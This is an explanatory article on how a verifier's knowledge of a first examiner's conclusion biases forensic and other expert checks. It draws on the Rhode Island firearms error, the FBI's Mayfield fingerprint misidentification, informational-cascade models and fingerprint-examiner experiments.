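# How knowing an earlier conclusion biases experts asked to verify it

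## What a second examiner adds when the first answer is hidden or known

In verification, a second expert examines the same material to catch the first expert's errors. Crime laboratories verify fingerprint and firearms comparisons, screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and pathologists ask colleagues for second opinions on biopsies. Journals and funders similarly send one manuscript or proposal to several reviewers. In AI, external evaluators play this role by testing a developer's models or reviewing its safety findings. In all these fields, the second expert may know the first one's conclusion before starting, which can change their own.

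A firearms case from Rhode Island went through two examinations and two verifications and still ended in error. In 2021 an examiner at the state crime laboratory compared thirteen fired cartridge cases with test shots from a Glock pistol in evidence, and concluded that the pistol had fired all thirteen. A colleague verified the identification. The original examiner later became unable to testify, so in 2024 the colleague examined the evidence again and reached the same result, and the unit's third examiner verified that. All three were wrong. The cartridge cases came from another Glock, which the Boston police held, according to Rhode Island PBS's *What Will It Take to Exonerate the Rhode Island State Crime Lab?*

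Nichols (2024), in *Report of Findings*, reviewed the case for the laboratory and thought the error was avoidable. The examiners had relied on one scraped mark typical of Glock pistols, in which some fine lines matched by chance. The marks from the breech face, the surface the cartridge sits against when it fires, differed clearly enough to rule out the pistol on their own. Nichols blamed a lack of diligence, probably compounded by confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or weigh evidence in favour of a conclusion already held or suggested. He inferred the bias after the fact, however, and carelessness repeated three times could have produced the same record.

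The laboratory's rules called for blind verification whenever possible, meaning that the second examiner records a conclusion before learning the first examiner's. In non-blind verification, the second examiner knows the first conclusion from the start. In this case the blinding failed. The laboratory's worksheet appears to have held both examiners' results, and the man who verified the case in 2024 told Nichols that the original examiner had let slip in conversation that the first conclusion was an identification.

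Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe both non-blind and blind verification at the Houston Forensic Science Center. Normally the verifier can view the first examiner's notes and conclusions. For a blind verification, the laboratory masks both. Once both examiners have finished, the section manager reviews the two results before the examiners compare their answers and decide whether they need further consultation. *Blind testing in firearms* puts blind verification at one case a month.

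The same terms apply in other fields. The first examiner reaches a conclusion and the second examiner checks it, though radiologists call an examiner a "reader" and journals say "reviewer". In arbitration, a third expert or a panel settles a disagreement between the two. Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the examiners, and is seldom available in casework. In sequential unblinding, each later examiner sees the earlier conclusions before judging. Linear sequential unmasking, despite its similar name, is a remedy in which the examiner records a judgement of the evidence before receiving further information in a fixed order.

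### How the first answer reaches the second examiner

Expectation bias is seeing or judging something differently because of what one has been led to expect. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) give examples from firearms work in which the paperwork alone creates the expectation, such as submission forms that read "Please match these bullets to this gun". An examiner needs the bullets, and perhaps the type of ammunition, to judge the marks. Such a request is not task-relevant, because it only suggests the answer. A colleague's conclusion is not task-relevant either, and it carries more authority than a form.

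In a 2023 proficiency test, 280 participants judged whether four bullets came from the same gun as a set of samples, and none did. AFTE (2024), the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, investigated because 61 participants had reported at least one identification. One of them, an examiner with more than two decades of casework, spent nearly ten hours on the test and wrongly identified a single bullet. A qualified colleague at the same laboratory then verified the result "independently, but not blinded", and agreed without further discussion. Knowledge of the first answer may not explain that agreement, because 53 of the 280 participants, about one in five, made the same wrong identification of that bullet, and a blind verifier could well have made it too.

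Anchoring is a more gradual effect, in which an examiner starts from the first value or verdict she sees and adjusts too little from it. It matters most when conclusions are graded. Suppose a second examiner, working alone, would have called some evidence weak support for a common source, but she learns that a colleague called it very strong. She may move down one step to "strong" and sincerely believe that she has corrected the colleague's overstatement.

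Knowing the first answer also affects where an examiner looks. In a *selective search* for support, the examiner looks longest where agreement is likely and stops after finding enough of it. The Rhode Island examiners' reliance on one mark fits this description. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment with fingerprint databases, which return a ranked list of candidates. Researchers secretly shuffled the list before examiners saw it, and the examiners spent more time on whichever print the shuffled list ranked highest. Because the order was random, the quality of the prints does not explain the extra time. The suggestion came from a machine, however, and a colleague's verdict may have a stronger or weaker effect.

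The other influences are social. Scurich and Albright report that in the only field study of verification in firearms work, knowing the first conclusion suppressed disagreement more when the first examiner had higher professional status than the verifier. Disagreeing also has drawbacks. In Houston it can lead to another consultation. In Rhode Island the laboratory reported unresolved disagreements as "inconclusive", so a dissenting verifier would have cancelled a colleague's identification without replacing it. (Nichols advised the laboratory to drop the rule and consider a third examiner.) The examiner who repeated the work in 2024 had another reason to agree because he had signed the verification three years earlier, and Nichols thought it highly unlikely that he would contradict himself.

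These routes to bias need different remedies. Hiding the first answer keeps it from biasing the second examiner through expectation, anchoring or selective search during the examination. It protects against deference only until the examiners meet to compare results, when the junior examiner may still defer to the senior one.

### When following a colleague is reasonable

A second examiner still has reason to give weight to a competent colleague's conclusion, because it is evidence about the material.

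An invented example shows both the benefit and the risk of knowing the first answer. Suppose that a match and a non-match are equally likely before anyone looks. The first examiner reports a match, and his record shows that he does so 90 times as often for true matches as for non-matches. What the second examiner sees in the marks is mild evidence against a match, being three times as likely if they don't match as if they do. On her observation alone, the probability of a match is 25%. If she also takes her colleague's report into account, the odds are 90 to 3, or 30 to 1, in favour of a match, a probability of about 97%. She should believe the marks match, and if someone wants her single best answer, she should say "match".

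Suppose the second examiner writes "match" in the file as a verification. A judge or detective who reads it sees two experts agreeing and treats the second report as new support. Her answer has become more accurate, but the file has become more misleading because it omits her doubt, which was the only thing she contributed. Two reports that draw on the same source must not count as independent findings, even if both examiners reached their conclusions honestly.

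A bias that both examiners share can start before the first examination. *Biased and Biasing* uses the term "bias cascade" for errors that pass down a chain of experts, and gives the example of a suicide that police describe as a homicide when they brief the crime-scene investigators. The investigators may then fail to collect evidence of suicide. If the pathologist receives the same briefing before the autopsy, the investigators and the pathologist agree on homicide because of the briefing.

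Reasonable updating turns into bias when the second examiner gives the first answer more weight than her colleague's record deserves, or when the answer changes what she sees. If she perceives agreement in the marks because she expects it, and then treats that perception as support for her colleague's conclusion, she has used his opinion twice. Reasonable updating and bias both increase agreement, so a study that finds less disagreement among non-blind examiners has shown influence, but it needs ground truth to determine whether accuracy rose or fell. Scurich and Albright point out that the firearms field study lacked ground truth.

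In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out what happens when reasonable people copy one another in sequence. Their first example is the submission of their own paper. A referee who cannot judge its quality perfectly and learns that another journal has rejected it should lean towards rejection. A third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further.

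In the simplest version of the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each receives a private signal that is correct with probability *p* > 1/2, and sees earlier people's decisions but not their signals. The first person follows their signal. The second does the same if their signal agrees with the first decision, and tosses a coin if it conflicts, because the two pieces of evidence then balance. If the first two decisions are the same, the third person does best to copy them whatever their own signal, and so does everyone afterwards. This is an informational cascade, in which decisions no longer depend on private information and so convey none to later people.

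Seeing earlier decisions can make a group much less accurate. With *p* at 0.8, one person deciding alone errs 20% of the time. By the formula of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people who decide in turn, each seeing the earlier decisions, still settle on the wrong answer about 14% of the time, however long the queue. A majority vote among eleven people who each relied only on their own signal would err about 1.2% of the time. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, also reached the general result that looking at earlier decisions is rational for each person but leads to an inefficient outcome for the group.

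Bikhchandani and colleagues also compare this arrangement with one in which later people see the earlier signals themselves. Information then keeps accumulating, and a long enough run of contrary signals reverses the group's choice. This suggests that the first examiner's observations are more useful to a later examiner than the verdict alone, provided each examiner recorded their observations before seeing the other's.

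The Rhode Island case shows how a confirmed answer can also lead people to discount later evidence. In April 2022 a national ballistics centre issued a lead linking the cartridge cases to the other Glock. Such leads are unconfirmed, and some are false. Nichols reasoned that an investigator had little reason to pursue this one because the laboratory had already confirmed a different pistol, and that the examiners would have assumed it was false.

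Experts disagree about whether laboratories should blind every verification. Scurich and Albright see no legitimate reason for any verification to be non-blind. Nichols, a firearms examiner by background, points to the value of collaboration in casework and doubts that a small laboratory can blind every check. The two positions are partly compatible. Collaboration may well improve the laboratory's final answer, but an examiner who helped reach that answer cannot then check it independently. A laboratory can have both collaboration and an independent check if it records both examiners' judgements before letting them confer.

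### How much a confirmation is worth

A simple model puts numbers on the difference. It is this reference's own, and its only purpose is to make the later cases comparable. Suppose that a second examiner who knows the first answer adopts it with probability *c*, and otherwise judges alone, just as a blind examiner would. Call *c* the conformity rate. Let *f*₁ be the rate at which first examiners wrongly report a match when the items come from different sources, and *f*₂ the same rate for second examiners judging alone. A false positive survives verification if the first examiner makes it and the second either copies it or makes the same mistake unaided. The rate at which this happens is

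*f*₁ × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*₂).

If both error rates are 1%, then without verification 100 false matches would get through in every 10,000 comparisons of items from different sources. A blind second examiner (*c* = 0) cuts that to 1. At *c* = 0.15 about 16 get through, and at *c* = 0.7 about 70, so at the higher value the second examination removes fewer than a third of the false matches.

The value of a confirmation falls even faster at first. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the confirmation is if the first examiner was right than if he was wrong. Suppose that an examiner judging alone recognises 90% of true matches. A blind confirmation then has a ratio of 0.90 to 0.01, or 90. With conformity the ratio becomes

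(*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.90) ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01),

which is about 5.8 at *c* = 0.15 and about 1.4 at *c* = 0.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the confirmation carried no information at all.

The last column of the table gives the resulting probabilities for a case in which the odds of a match were 1 to 100 before anyone examined the items. The first examiner's report of a match raises the probability to 47%.

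| Conformity rate *c* | False matches surviving per 10,000 different-source comparisons | Likelihood ratio of the confirmation | Probability of a true match after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 1 | 90 | 99% |
| 0.15 | 16 | 5.8 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 1.4 | 55% |

Anyone who assumes the two examiners worked separately will believe the figure in the top row, whichever row applies. Blind checking does create more work. By the same arithmetic, a blind second examiner fails to confirm 10 of every 100 correct matches, compared with 3 at *c* = 0.7, and each unconfirmed match needs discussion or arbitration.

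The values 0.15 and 0.7 come from measured rates of disagreement. If blind examiners disagree with the first answer in a proportion *d* of cases, the model implies that non-blind examiners disagree in (1 − *c*) × *d*, because those who copy never disagree. It follows that

*c* = 1 − (non-blind disagreement ÷ blind disagreement).

For firearms comparisons in the Netherlands, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* reports disagreement of 12.5% in non-blind review and 42.3% in blind review, which gives a *c* of about 0.70. For English breast screening, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports 33.01% non-blind and 38.61% blind in cases where the first reader had recalled the woman for further tests, which gives a *c* of about 0.15. The 1% error rates in the worked example are round numbers and describe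 neither setting.

A conformity rate measures how much of the second opinion repeats the first, not how biased the second examiner was. In the cascade model above, two equally good and perfectly rational people disagree half as often when the second can see the first decision, because the second tosses a coin whenever the evidence conflicts. Their *c* is 0.5, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. For someone deciding how far to trust a confirmation, the amount of repetition is more useful to know than the amount of bias, whether or not the repetition was sensible.

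The model's weakest assumption is that blind examiners err independently, because some items are hard for everybody. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that independent re-examination would contradict 81% of false negatives, in which an examiner wrongly excludes the true source of a print, and corroborate the other 19%. The examiners' overall false negative rate was 8.8%, so a second examiner was about twice as likely as usual to make this error where the first had made it. Examiners who retook the test months later repeated about 30% of their own false negatives, which is a reason to give a re-examination to somebody new even when the first examiner does not remember the earlier decision.

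Blinding helps less when the same marks mislead both examiners, because it only prevents the second from copying the first's error. If, for illustration, the 19% also applied to false positives and replaced *f*₂, blind verification would let through 19 false matches per 10,000 instead of 1, while non-blind verification at *c* = 0.7 would let through 76 instead of 70. Blinding would then reduce surviving errors fourfold, compared with seventyfold in the simple example. A blind confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.7.

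The conformity rate *c* may also vary between items and with the first answer. If second examiners rely on a colleague mostly when the material is poor, and first examiners err mostly on that same material, then conformity on the errors is higher than the average rate suggests. In the English data, when the first reader had not recalled the woman, second readers recalled 2.33% when blind and 2.32% when not, according to Cooper and colleagues' model estimates for women at their first screen. That puts *c* close to zero after a negative answer, compared with 0.15 after a positive one. Missed cases therefore need a separate calculation that replaces *f*₁ and *f*₂ with the rate at which examiners miss them and uses a conformity rate taken from negative first answers.

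## The FBI's verified misidentification of Brandon Mayfield

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, because its laboratory had matched his left index finger to a print from the Madrid train bombings. Three FBI examiners had endorsed the match, and a court-appointed expert then agreed. The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The fullest account of the error is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Office of the Inspector General at the US Department of Justice. Because the true source of the print was known, the Inspector General could check the examiners' work feature by feature.

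### From the bag of detonators to the withdrawal

The bombs of 11 March 2004 killed about 200 people. In a stolen van near one of the stations, the Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators with fingerprints on it, and they sent images to the FBI through Interpol. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's latent print units, marked seven features on the latent print (one left on an object) that the Spanish had numbered 17. He then searched the FBI's databases, which held the known prints (those taken deliberately, usually in ink) of more than 47 million people. Mayfield's were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager. They came fourth on the computer's list of 20 candidates from the criminal file.

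Green had no earlier examiner's conclusion to rely on when he began comparing the prints on 16 March, and he knew Mayfield only by an FBI number. But before he finished, he asked his unit chief, Michael Wieners, to look at the two prints side by side, and Wieners said the comparison looked good. Green then concluded that Mayfield had left the print and, as was normal practice, stopped checking the other candidates on the list.

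The rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Like every FBI verifier at the time, Massey knew from the start that a colleague had made the identification. He waited for Mayfield's original inked prints to arrive and verified the match on 19 March.

Wieners was the third examiner and knew both earlier conclusions. He reviewed his colleagues' results without doing a complete examination of his own, and agreed with them. He told the Inspector General that the upper left part of the print had given him "heartburn from the get-go". It contained clear details that matched nothing on Mayfield's finger, which Green explained as the mark of a separate touch.

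At least two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally around this time, and both noticed dissimilarities. One decided the comparison was too difficult for the time he had. Green showed the prints to the other because he was proud of the identification. That examiner did not believe the separate-touch explanation, but he was also short of time and gave the prints back. He thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Neither was the official verifier, so neither had to reach a conclusion.

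On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. Two days later the FBI laboratory told the bureau's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" in the match, without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's reasoning. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity, but several differences troubled them, including in the upper left of the print. They agreed to look again, and the director of their laboratory assigned three teams, who by then knew both the FBI's conclusion and its arguments.

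The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, because it feared that press leaks would prompt him to flee. On 17 May the court appointed Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's lawyers had selected, to review the identification, so Moses also knew the conclusion he was checking. He agreed with it on 19 May, the same day the Spanish police told the FBI that the print was Daoud's. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. The laboratory at first declared the print of "no value" for identification, but in July it formally identified Daoud as the source.

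### The causes the Inspector General weighed

The Inspector General divided the possible causes into those that had contributed to the error and those for which there was not enough evidence, and did not estimate how much any of them mattered.

The first cause on the list is the unusual similarity between Mayfield's and Daoud's prints. Green had charted 15 points, places where a ridge ends or splits, at which the latent print seemed to agree with Mayfield's. Ten of them also broadly agreed with Daoud's print in location, direction and the number of ridges in between. The Inspector General found no example in the literature of prints from different people that shared more than eight or nine such points in sequence. A database search makes these near-misses more likely because it selects the prints most like the latent one. When the true source is not on file, as in Daoud's case, the examiner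 gets only the closest wrong candidates.

The other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General attributed them to circular reasoning, in which an examiner reads features of the known print into a blurred latent one. Green's markings are direct evidence of this. He marked seven features for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's print. After seeing it, he changed his reading of five of them, and the changes brought them closer to Mayfield's. His first reading had been correct for four of those five. This bias came from the suspect's print, before any colleague had reached a conclusion that Green could follow.

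Three more major causes concern how the examiners treated the remaining evidence. They relied on pores and other tiny details, none of which turned out to match anything in Daoud's prints. Wieners had found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots were missing from a second impression of the same finger taken on the same day. The examiners also explained away too many differences and gave too much weight to similarities of poor quality. Of the ten points that did exist, they had correctly identified whether the ridge ended or split in only three.

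The three outside examiners the Inspector General consulted agreed that the differences, taken together, should have ruled Mayfield out. But they already knew the print was Daoud's, and that knowledge can make differences look more obvious than they were, which is expectation bias against a match. The objections the Spanish raised in April are better evidence that a careful examiner could have seen the problem, because no one had yet identified the print as Daoud's.

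The last major cause was the laboratory's failure to re-examine the print after the Spanish report. The Inspector General blamed this on overconfidence in the FBI's examiners and thought the laboratory should have given the prints to someone who had not yet committed to a conclusion.

When the laboratory made the identification in March, it did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim, that his wife was an Egyptian immigrant, or that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The examiners had learned much of this from the field investigation by the time the Spanish report arrived. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have looked again with more scepticism if the match had been to somebody like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's religion was not the sole or primary reason for the failure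 to reconsider, but that it and the other facts about him had probably contributed.

### The dispute over verification

The Inspector General and the FBI's own advisers disagreed about verification. The advisers were seven outside fingerprint experts whom the laboratory convened for two days in June 2004. They listed as one of the primary causes that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the examinations by Massey and Wieners. The FBI's published account, Stacey's *Report on the Erroneous Fingerprint Individualization in the Madrid Train Bombing Case* (2005), says that "to disagree was not an expected response." *FBI Analysts Faulted in Arrest of Portland Lawyer*, in the Los Angeles Times, summarised that account more strongly, as finding that the other two analysts did not dare to challenge a highly respected supervisor.

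The Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that the verification procedure had contributed to the misidentification. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning. Other witnesses said he was careful and did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion, and several colleagues said that another examiner's identification would not influence him. Most importantly, Moses, who worked outside the laboratory and had no colleagues there to please, had reached the same conclusion.

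Moses's agreement is good evidence that the error did not require pressure from colleagues, but it is not evidence against expectation or anchoring, because Moses also began with the FBI's answer. He later recalled that eight matching points moved him "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The colleagues' assurances about Massey are also weak evidence against these biases, since a diligent and independent-minded verifier can still see what he expects to see.

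Wieners is the only later examiner on record as saying that the earlier conclusions biased him, which he attributed to his high regard for Green and Massey. The Inspector General gave this admission little weight as evidence about the procedure, because no rule had required Wieners to verify anything. The admission is more useful as evidence about how knowing a colleague's answer affects an examiner, though Wieners made it after learning that the answer was wrong.

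The laboratory's general record also gives some reason to doubt its verification process. Wieners had been a unit chief since 2001, and although his unit had completed thousands of identifications in that time, he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. The Inspector General suggested that either the initial examiners may have been cautious because they knew their work would be checked, or verification may not have been screening out many errors. Some disagreements may also have been settled in conversation before they reached Wieners.

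We cannot tell from this case whether a blind verifier would have caught the error, because the prints were so alike that a blind verifier might have made the same mistake. The conformity model from the previous section shows that the more misleading the prints are, the weaker a verifier's agreement is as evidence that he followed his colleague. Suppose a blind verifier had an even chance of wrongly matching these two prints. With a conformity rate of 0.7, a non-blind verifier would have matched them 85% of the time, so Massey's agreement is only 1.7 times as likely at that rate as it would be with no conformity. For an ordinary pair, which a blind verifier would wrongly match 1% of the time, the same agreement would be about 70 times as likely.

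Knowing the FBI's answer also did not make agreement inevitable, since the Spanish teams and the two informal viewers resisted it to different degrees. Comparing blind with non-blind examiners requires an experiment, and researchers later ran one in which they falsely told examiners that the prints came from the Mayfield case.

Blinding the verifier would also have left the best-documented bias in place. A blind verifier still sees the suspect's print beside the latent one and can read features of the suspect's print into the latent, as Green did. The Inspector General thought Green would probably have avoided that mistake if he had recorded the features he could clearly see in the latent print before fully comparing it with Mayfield's. The Inspector General made no similar claim about blind verification in the review.

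### Other errors that came to light

Verification had failed to catch false fingerprint matches before Mayfield's. In *More than Zero*, Cole (2005) collected the publicly known cases of mistaken fingerprint identification and found 22 from 1920 onwards. In more than half of them, at least one other analyst had corroborated the mistake.

The Mayfield case cannot show how often verification fails, because the errors that come to light are not a representative sample. An error becomes public only when something contradicts it, such as an alibi, a confession by someone else or a second laboratory with its own suspects. In Mayfield's case, a foreign police force had its own copy of the evidence and found the true source, which is help most defendants do not have. Ken Smith, one of the seven experts on the FBI's panel, told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 erroneous identifications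 in 14 years on the certification board of a professional association. Cole found fewer publicly known cases from a period of some 85 years. All but one of Smith's cases had begun with a computer search, as Mayfield's did.

The share of corroborated errors is also misleading because laboratories never report the false matches that verifiers catch, so those matches cannot enter a collection like Cole's. If a laboratory verifies every identification, all its exposed errors are corroborated, however good or bad the checking is. In the previous section's example, blind verification let through one false match in 100 and non-blind verification as many as 70, but a second examiner had signed every one that got through. Selection can also lower the share, because courts and defence lawyers are less likely to challenge a match that two experts support, so some corroborated errors will stay hidden.

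Cole thought the known cases were a small part of the total. *Study of faulty fingerprints debunks forensic science 'zero error' claim* (2005), a news report on his work, reports his estimate that American examiners could be making up to a thousand false matches a year. A list of 22 exposed cases cannot be used to calculate or test such a rate.

### What the FBI changed

The laboratory first rechecked 16 earlier identifications that, like Mayfield's, had come from a database search with a digital image. It gave each to a different examiner who did not know the original conclusion, and all 16 were upheld. With so few cases, that result is statistically compatible with a false-match rate as high as 17%. The Inspector General thought the selection was too narrow, because digital images had not caused the Mayfield error and about 1,200 identifications had come from database searches.

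The rules on verification, which had required only a signature from the verifier, were to change more substantially. Review teams from outside the latent print units recommended that verifiers document their examinations as fully as first examiners, and that one verification in each laboratory report be blind. The blind verifier would receive decoy prints along with the pair that the first examiner had matched. Up to 10% of these packages would contain no match, so that the verifier could not assume that somebody had already made an identification. In the report's other verifications, the verifier would still know the first conclusion. The section chief, Melissa Smrz, said that the laboratory would implement all the recommendations. The changes were still under way when the Inspector General reported in March 2006.

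The Inspector General found no proof that the lack of blind verification had caused the error, but still supported the practice. The proposed design had a flaw, however. The blind check would come first in each case and look different from the others, so verifiers would know when to be especially careful. A better arrangement would mix a small number of non-matching pairs into all verifications, with someone other than the first examiner choosing them. One consultant doubted that the laboratory could find enough of these pairs, because non-matching prints similar enough to be challenging are rare.

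Two further proposals would have applied directly to a case like Mayfield's. The Inspector General asked the laboratory to consider a second independent verification whenever examiners had matched only one latent print to a person and had found that person through a database search. The review teams wanted a formal process for resolving conflicts when a verifier declined to confirm an identification. The Inspector General feared that this would let colleagues talk the verifier into agreeing, especially if the verifier would otherwise be ruled wrong, and suggested having new examiners restart the examination instead.

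## Experiments with fingerprint examiners who know an earlier conclusion

Researchers soon used the Mayfield error to test other examiners. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five pairs of prints back to the working examiners who had matched them in criminal cases in 2000. A colleague handed each examiner the prints and falsely said they were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing. The examiners therefore had reason to expect a non-match, but two other experienced examiners had checked all five pairs without hearing any story and judged that they matched.

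The five examiners had 17 years' experience on average. Each had agreed months earlier to be tested at some point in the following year, so they mistook the test for ordinary work. None knew Mayfield's print by sight. They had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background information and judge only the prints. One examiner matched the pair again. Three now called their pair a definite non-match, and the remaining examiner said there was too little information to decide.

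Five people are too few to estimate how common such changes are, since four out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Dror and colleagues replied that if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the others had changed their minds, about 10% would still have been susceptible (strictly 8%, or four in fifty). But examiners also change their minds without being told any story, and the experiment had no comparison group that re-examined old matches without one.

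*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* gives a rough substitute for that group. Examiners in that study saw 265 of their own correct identifications again after about seven months and failed to repeat 29, only nine of which became exclusions. At a rate of 29 in 265, four or more of five examiners would change their conclusions about six times in 10,000. On pairs the examiners had rated difficult, however, they repeated only 69% of identifications, which raises the chance to about 3.5%. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain the changes, though it is a more plausible explanation if the five pairs were hard.

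The story was also much stronger than anything a verifier normally hears. A colleague who says that a pair is the FBI's acknowledged mistake has nearly told the examiner the correct answer, and anyone who believed him could sensibly guess "non-match". The examiners' mistake was to report that expectation as a finding from the prints, after being instructed to set it aside. The story also pushed them towards exclusion, whereas Mayfield's verifiers knew of an identification. The experiment shows that context can change an expert's conclusion, but not that verifiers will endorse a colleague's false match.

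Milder information had a smaller effect. Langenburg's *Issues of Bias and Statistics* summarises a second experiment by Dror and Charlton, in which six experts each re-examined eight pairs from their own past cases. Some pairs came with case information, such as a suspect's confession. The experts changed 6 of the 48 decisions, four when they had biasing information and two when they had none. That is 12.5%, close to the 10% to 14% of decisions that examiners changed in the seven-month retest, where they had no case information. The well-known figure of four in five comes from the experiment that used the Mayfield story, and it is a poor guide to how often ordinary case information changes a decision.

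### Verifiers who see a colleague's conclusions

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) came closer to real verification in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*. They recruited 43 experienced examiners, partly at a professional conference in Boston, and divided them into three groups without telling them. All the examiners judged the same six pairs of prints and could answer identification, exclusion or inconclusive.

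The 15 examiners in the control group received only the prints. Another 12 received the prints and a worksheet with a conclusion for each pair, supposedly from an examiner "trained to competency". The remaining 16 received a worksheet that an internationally known fingerprint expert presented as his own work on a real case, along with a copy of an official report of his conclusions.

In three of the six pairs, both prints came from the same finger. One of the non-matching pairs was a near miss from a database search, the kind of pair that had misled the FBI. The worksheets listed four identifications, one exclusion and one inconclusive result. Since only three pairs matched, at least one of the four identifications was false. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 86 students who had no fingerprint training.

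Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, list the errors by group:

| Group | False identifications | Erroneous exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, no earlier conclusions (15) | 1 | 3 |
| Experts, competent examiner's conclusions (12) | 0 | 0 |
| Experts, famous expert's conclusions (16) | 0 | 0 |
| Students, no earlier conclusions | 7 | 11 |
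| Students, competent examiner's conclusions | 7 | 10 |
| Students, famous expert's conclusions | 10 | 1 |

All four errors came from the control group, and the experts who knew an earlier answer made none. If that knowledge had made no difference, the chance of all four errors falling in the control group would have been about 1.4%. Langenburg and colleagues report that the experts who knew an earlier answer also gave significantly fewer definite answers than the control group, and were especially reluctant to declare an identification. The earlier conclusions therefore made them more cautious.

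None of the 28 experts who saw a worksheet with a false identification copied it. At the conformity rate of 0.7 from the first section, about 20 would have. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that verifiers simply agree. A sample of 28 cannot rule out a true copying rate of up to about 10%, which would still matter in a busy laboratory, but it does rule out widespread copying under these conditions. The conformity model also assumes that knowing an answer can only increase agreement with it, and that assumption did not hold for these examiners.

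The experts made fewer mistakes partly because they reached a definite conclusion less often, but this caution doesn't mean they judged independently. A verifier who retreats to "inconclusive" on a true match has also let the first answer affect her judgement. In a laboratory, that result can prevent either a correct identification or a false one, and a single "inconclusive" from a Mayfield verifier might have prevented the false identification in that case.

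Langenburg and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish between the possible reasons for the examiners' caution. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) note in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* that examiners work in a culture that treats false identifications as more serious than erroneous exclusions. Examiners who know that they are about to endorse an identification may therefore require stronger evidence. People who receive a famous colleague's answers in a study may well suspect a trap. Answering "inconclusive" also has no consequences in an experiment, whereas in a laboratory it can start a dispute with a colleague.

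The students' results looked more like conformity. Those who had the famous expert's answers made ten false identifications, nine of them on the near miss, the pair that most needed an independent check. But if the three student groups were of similar size, his answers also made the students more accurate overall, with 11 errors against 18 in the control group. Most of his identifications were correct, so following him prevented nearly all the erroneous exclusions.

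Knowing an earlier answer may also change an examiner's confidence without changing the decision. In *Can knowledge of another person's decision bias fingerprint examinations?*, Huet (2017) left a fabricated match decision, attributed to a previous participant, in the room where people compared prints. It had no significant effect on whether they declared a match, but those who saw it and agreed with it were significantly more confident in their answers. The participants were not examiners, so it is uncertain how far this applies to professionals. If it does, a non-blind verifier could reach the same conclusion as a blind one and still overstate its strength in court.

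### How often non-blind verifiers accept an error

Other tests also found that verifiers who knew the earlier conclusion usually rejected it when it was a false identification. Pacheco and colleagues describe a 2006 exercise in which 16 experienced examiners each checked ten identifications, two of them wrong. None accepted a wrong one. Most of the false identifications in that project were probably clerical errors, such as writing down the wrong finger, which a verifier who compares the prints will catch easily.

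In Langenburg's *Performance Study of the ACE-V Process* (2009), six analysts from one laboratory checked one another's work knowing what the first analyst had concluded. They rejected all nine false identifications they received but caught none of the erroneous exclusions. The exclusions the analysts reported were correct 86% of the time without a verifier (14 exclusions) and 67% of the time with one (18 exclusions). The samples are small, but the difference in how verifiers handled the two kinds of error fits the explanation from professional culture, since a verifier who thinks of false identifications as the real danger has less reason to question an exclusion.

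The Miami-Dade study by Pacheco and colleagues was larger, with 109 examiners from across the United States. In the first rounds, the examiners made 42 false identifications. Many looked like clerical errors, though the researchers could not be sure. They sent 17 of the 42 as ordinary verifications to 14 other participants, none of whom agreed with any of the identifications.

The researchers also sent out some pairs as "second verifications", for which the examiner learned two earlier conclusions. Examiners agreed with 73.0% of the correct identifications in these pairs, compared with 94.2% when they knew of only one conclusion. If verifiers tended to follow their colleagues, the second conclusion should have increased agreement. Examiners also accepted 3.5% of the false identifications, compared with none in the ordinary verifications. The two conditions used different prints, so harder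 prints in the second verifications may explain some or all of both differences. Every verifier knew at least one earlier conclusion, so the study doesn't show what a blind verifier would have done.

Exclusions again looked more vulnerable. Examiners who unknowingly received their own earlier erroneous exclusions repeated 6.9% of them when they saw one earlier conclusion and 14.8% when they saw two. They repeated their correct identifications at almost the same rate either way.

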